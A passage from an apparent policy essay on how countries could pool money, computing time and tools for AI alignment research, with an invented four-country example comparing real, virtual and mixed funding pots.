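Such tools would probably include ways to check how much computing power a developer uses. Bucknall and colleagues judged this kind of verification fairly safe for rivals to work on together, so a joint funding call for it might attract countries that would never share confidential models. But the signatories appealed to a government that has not yet joined the Alignment Project, and they didn't say how much the work should cost.

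### An invented fund with four countries

In an invented example, countries A, B, C and D contribute £10 million, £4 million, £4 million and £2 million to an alignment fund, and reviewers rank six projects costing £4 million each. In the mixed pot, the countries pool a quarter of each contribution, £5 million in all, and use the pooled money only when a country's own money runs out.

The table shows how much money is left after each project, in £ million. The mixed pot starts with 7.5, 3, 3 and 1.5 in the national budgets and 5 in the common budget.

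| Rank | Cost by country | Real pot | Virtual pot (A, B, C, D) | Mixed pot (A, B, C, D; common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 4 | 16 | 6, 4, 4, 2 | 3.5, 3, 3, 1.5; 5 |
| 2 | A 2, B 2 | 12 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 1.5, 1, 3, 1.5; 5 |
| 3 | A 4 | 8 | 0, 2, 4, 2 | 0, 1, 3, 1.5; 2.5 |
| 4 | A 2, C 2 | 4 | A has no money | 0, 1, 1, 1.5; 0.5 |
| 5 | A 2, D 2 | 0 | A has no money | 2.5 needed from common money |
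| 6 | B 2, C 2 | Pot is empty | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 needed from common money |

The real pot funds projects 1 to 5 and spends all its money. The virtual pot funds projects 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the mixed pot funds projects 1 to 4. The virtual and mixed pots each leave £4 million unspent. The next table shows what each country's researchers receive, in £ million, with the return coefficient in brackets.

| Country | Pays in or pledges | Real pot | Virtual pot | Mixed pot |
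|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 (1.40) | 10 (1.25) | 12 (1.50) |
| B | 4 | 2 (0.50) | 4 (1.25) | 2 (0.63) |
| C | 4 | 2 (0.50) | 2 (0.63) | 2 (0.63) |
| D | 2 | 2 (1.00) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |

A's partners pay less for A's research under the mixed pot than under the real pot, even though A's coefficient is highest under the mixed pot. The coefficient is high because A's researchers win 75% of a smaller total. The mixed pot spends £4.5 million of its common money, all of it on A's researchers, and half of that came from A. If the fund returns what's left in proportion to contributions, £2.25 million crosses a border, compared with £4 million under the real pot. D's researchers get nothing under either the mixed or the virtual pot, but D pays £450,000 under the mixed pot and keeps its full £2 million under the virtual one.

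A quarter is too small a reserve in this case. If the countries pooled half of each contribution, the mixed pot would fund the same five projects as the real pot and leave nothing unspent. D's researchers would then win £2 million. This example doesn't show that half is the right share everywhere, but in the Eurostars simulation, a half-and-half pot also came close to a real one.

### How the result changes

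The choice of pot matters here because A's researchers need £14 million for the best five projects and A pays only £10 million. If project 3 belonged half to B and half to C, the best five projects would cost each country exactly what it had pledged, and any of the three pots would fund them. Countries whose researchers are about equally successful can choose a virtual pot and avoid the legal trouble of sending money abroad.

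A could also raise its contribution to £14 million. A virtual pot would then fund all six projects, with no money crossing a border and none left over.

Now suppose C contributes its £4 million as computing time instead of cash. If each of the best five projects needs £1 million of computing and £3 million in cash, C's time covers the computing for four of them. The other countries' £16 million pays for the fifth project's computing and the cash costs of all five. But if they are theory projects that each need only £200,000 of computing and £3.8 million in cash, the fund can afford only four, and £3.2 million of C's computing time goes unused. A virtual pot would be worse still, because C would have no cash to pay its own researchers' salaries. The members would also have to agree on a price for the computing time, ideally what the fund would pay for the same time elsewhere.

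Secrecy creates a different problem. Suppose project 3 uses a company's unreleased model, and the company lets only A and B see the results. C and D provide 30% of a real pot, so they would pay £1.2 million for research they can't read. A could instead pay for project 3 itself and put its other £6 million into the pot. The pot would then hold £16 million, exactly enough for projects 1, 2, 4 and 5. The same five projects would go ahead, and C and D would pay only for open research. But reviewers from C and D might not be allowed to read project 3's full proposal, so the panel would struggle to rank it.

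### Theory

A mixed pot, with about half the money in common and one lead agency running it, looks like the best choice for theory. A small country may have one excellent theorist in a good year and none in the next, so its national budget will rarely match what its researchers deserve. The common money can make up the difference. The fund should let theorists apply without foreign partners, and it can select proposals more slowly than it could for experiments.

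But this works only if reviewers can tell which theory projects are better. In the invented example, the mixed pot and the virtual pot spend the same amount and differ only in whether they fund project 4 or project 6. If the reviewers' ranking of those two is little better than chance, the mixed pot has sent £2.25 million across borders for almost no benefit. Alignment theory may be especially hard to rank because a proof can take years to turn out useful. The members could start with a smaller reserve and increase it if highly ranked projects turn out better.

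### Experiments that need large computers

Countries can buy time on a large computer together, as EuroHPC's members do, and reserve some hours for the best proposals from any of them. The EU opened a call in July 2026 for up to seven AI gigafactories, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Abecassis and colleagues expected each to have more than 100,000 specialised chips. One per cent of one gigafactory's time would give alignment researchers the equivalent of 1,000 chips all year. Researchers would still need cash for salaries, so this arrangement should go alongside a grant fund.

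However, a public computer doesn't come with a company's best model. Researchers would have to use open models, which Abecassis and colleagues put between three and more than six months behind the best closed ones in 2025. They would miss any dangerous behaviour that appears only in the newest systems. Credits from an AI company might therefore be more useful than a larger public machine, even though they make the fund depend on that company. The case for public computing is stronger for problems that persist across generations of models, since researchers can study those on an older system.

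### Work with confidential models

Work on unreleased models suits a small group of governments that already trust each other, with an existing institute as host. Two governments can negotiate access with a developer faster than ten, and fewer people can leak the model. Governments also seem to prefer small groups. In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed an agreement to share information on AI risks, coordinate some tests and explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In September the UK had announced a partnership with the US on AI and defence, as Stan reports in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

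Petropoulos and colleagues propose an institution that combines a small group of full members with a larger group of partial members. Full members would pay more, vote and join the secure projects, while partial members would work only on less sensitive research. Members could suspend or expel a government that shared technology without permission. An alignment fund could use the same two levels, as long as partial members didn't pay for work they couldn't see.

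A secret alignment method protects people only from systems whose developers know the method. If a company outside the group builds a dangerous model because it never saw the method, the group's citizens may suffer too. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The group could reduce both problems by publishing the method and withholding only the model's details and any dangerous data. But some methods may reveal how to remove a safeguard, and those would have to stay secret.

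### Shared tools

Shared tools need the least pooling. One institute can maintain a piece of software and let the others copy it, as AISI does with Inspect. The repository in the Paris declaration could collect test software and results in a standard format, but the signatories named no budget for it. It risks remaining incomplete, as Europe's NETWATCH database did, which never came close to completion. Ten software engineers at £100,000 each would cost £1 million a year, or £100,000 for each member of the Network if split equally. Alternatively, each member could maintain some of the tools and pay its own staff.

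Every institute can use a free tool whether or not it contributes, so each may wait for another to maintain it. A shared budget would help, but it could also keep paying for software that nobody wants. The members could avoid this by renewing funding only for tools that several institutes use. An open repository should hold the testing software but not unpublished test questions, because developers could train models on them.

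### Whether national programmes would do better

A sceptic of all four designs could argue that each government should run a strong programme of its own and publish everything. Other countries would get the results without a treaty, a common panel or an argument over returns. A national agency can also fund researchers abroad, as the Alignment Project shows. In the invented example, A could pay another £4 million to fund the two projects that the virtual pot leaves unfunded, which is probably simpler than persuading B, C and D to send it money.

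This objection is serious because national programmes already do nearly all publicly funded research, and the European evaluations don't show that pooling reduced much duplication. For a country with many good researchers and a willing finance ministry, a larger national budget may well be the better choice.

A ministry may be reluctant to fund alignment research alone, because much of the benefit would go to other countries. Small countries also gain from borrowing another agency's reviewers, as Canada did. A research field that depends on one national programme is at risk if that programme stops, as AISI's alignment grants did after one round.

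The disagreement therefore depends on whether a pool brings in new money. If Canada would have spent its C$1 million on alignment anyway, joining the Alignment Project improved how it selected projects but didn't increase the amount of research. Otherwise, the pool added four projects to the field. Nobody appears to have measured this, but a fund could make it easier to measure by having each member report its national spending on alignment for the two years before it joins and promise not to cut it afterwards. The fund would then count only money above that level as a contribution.
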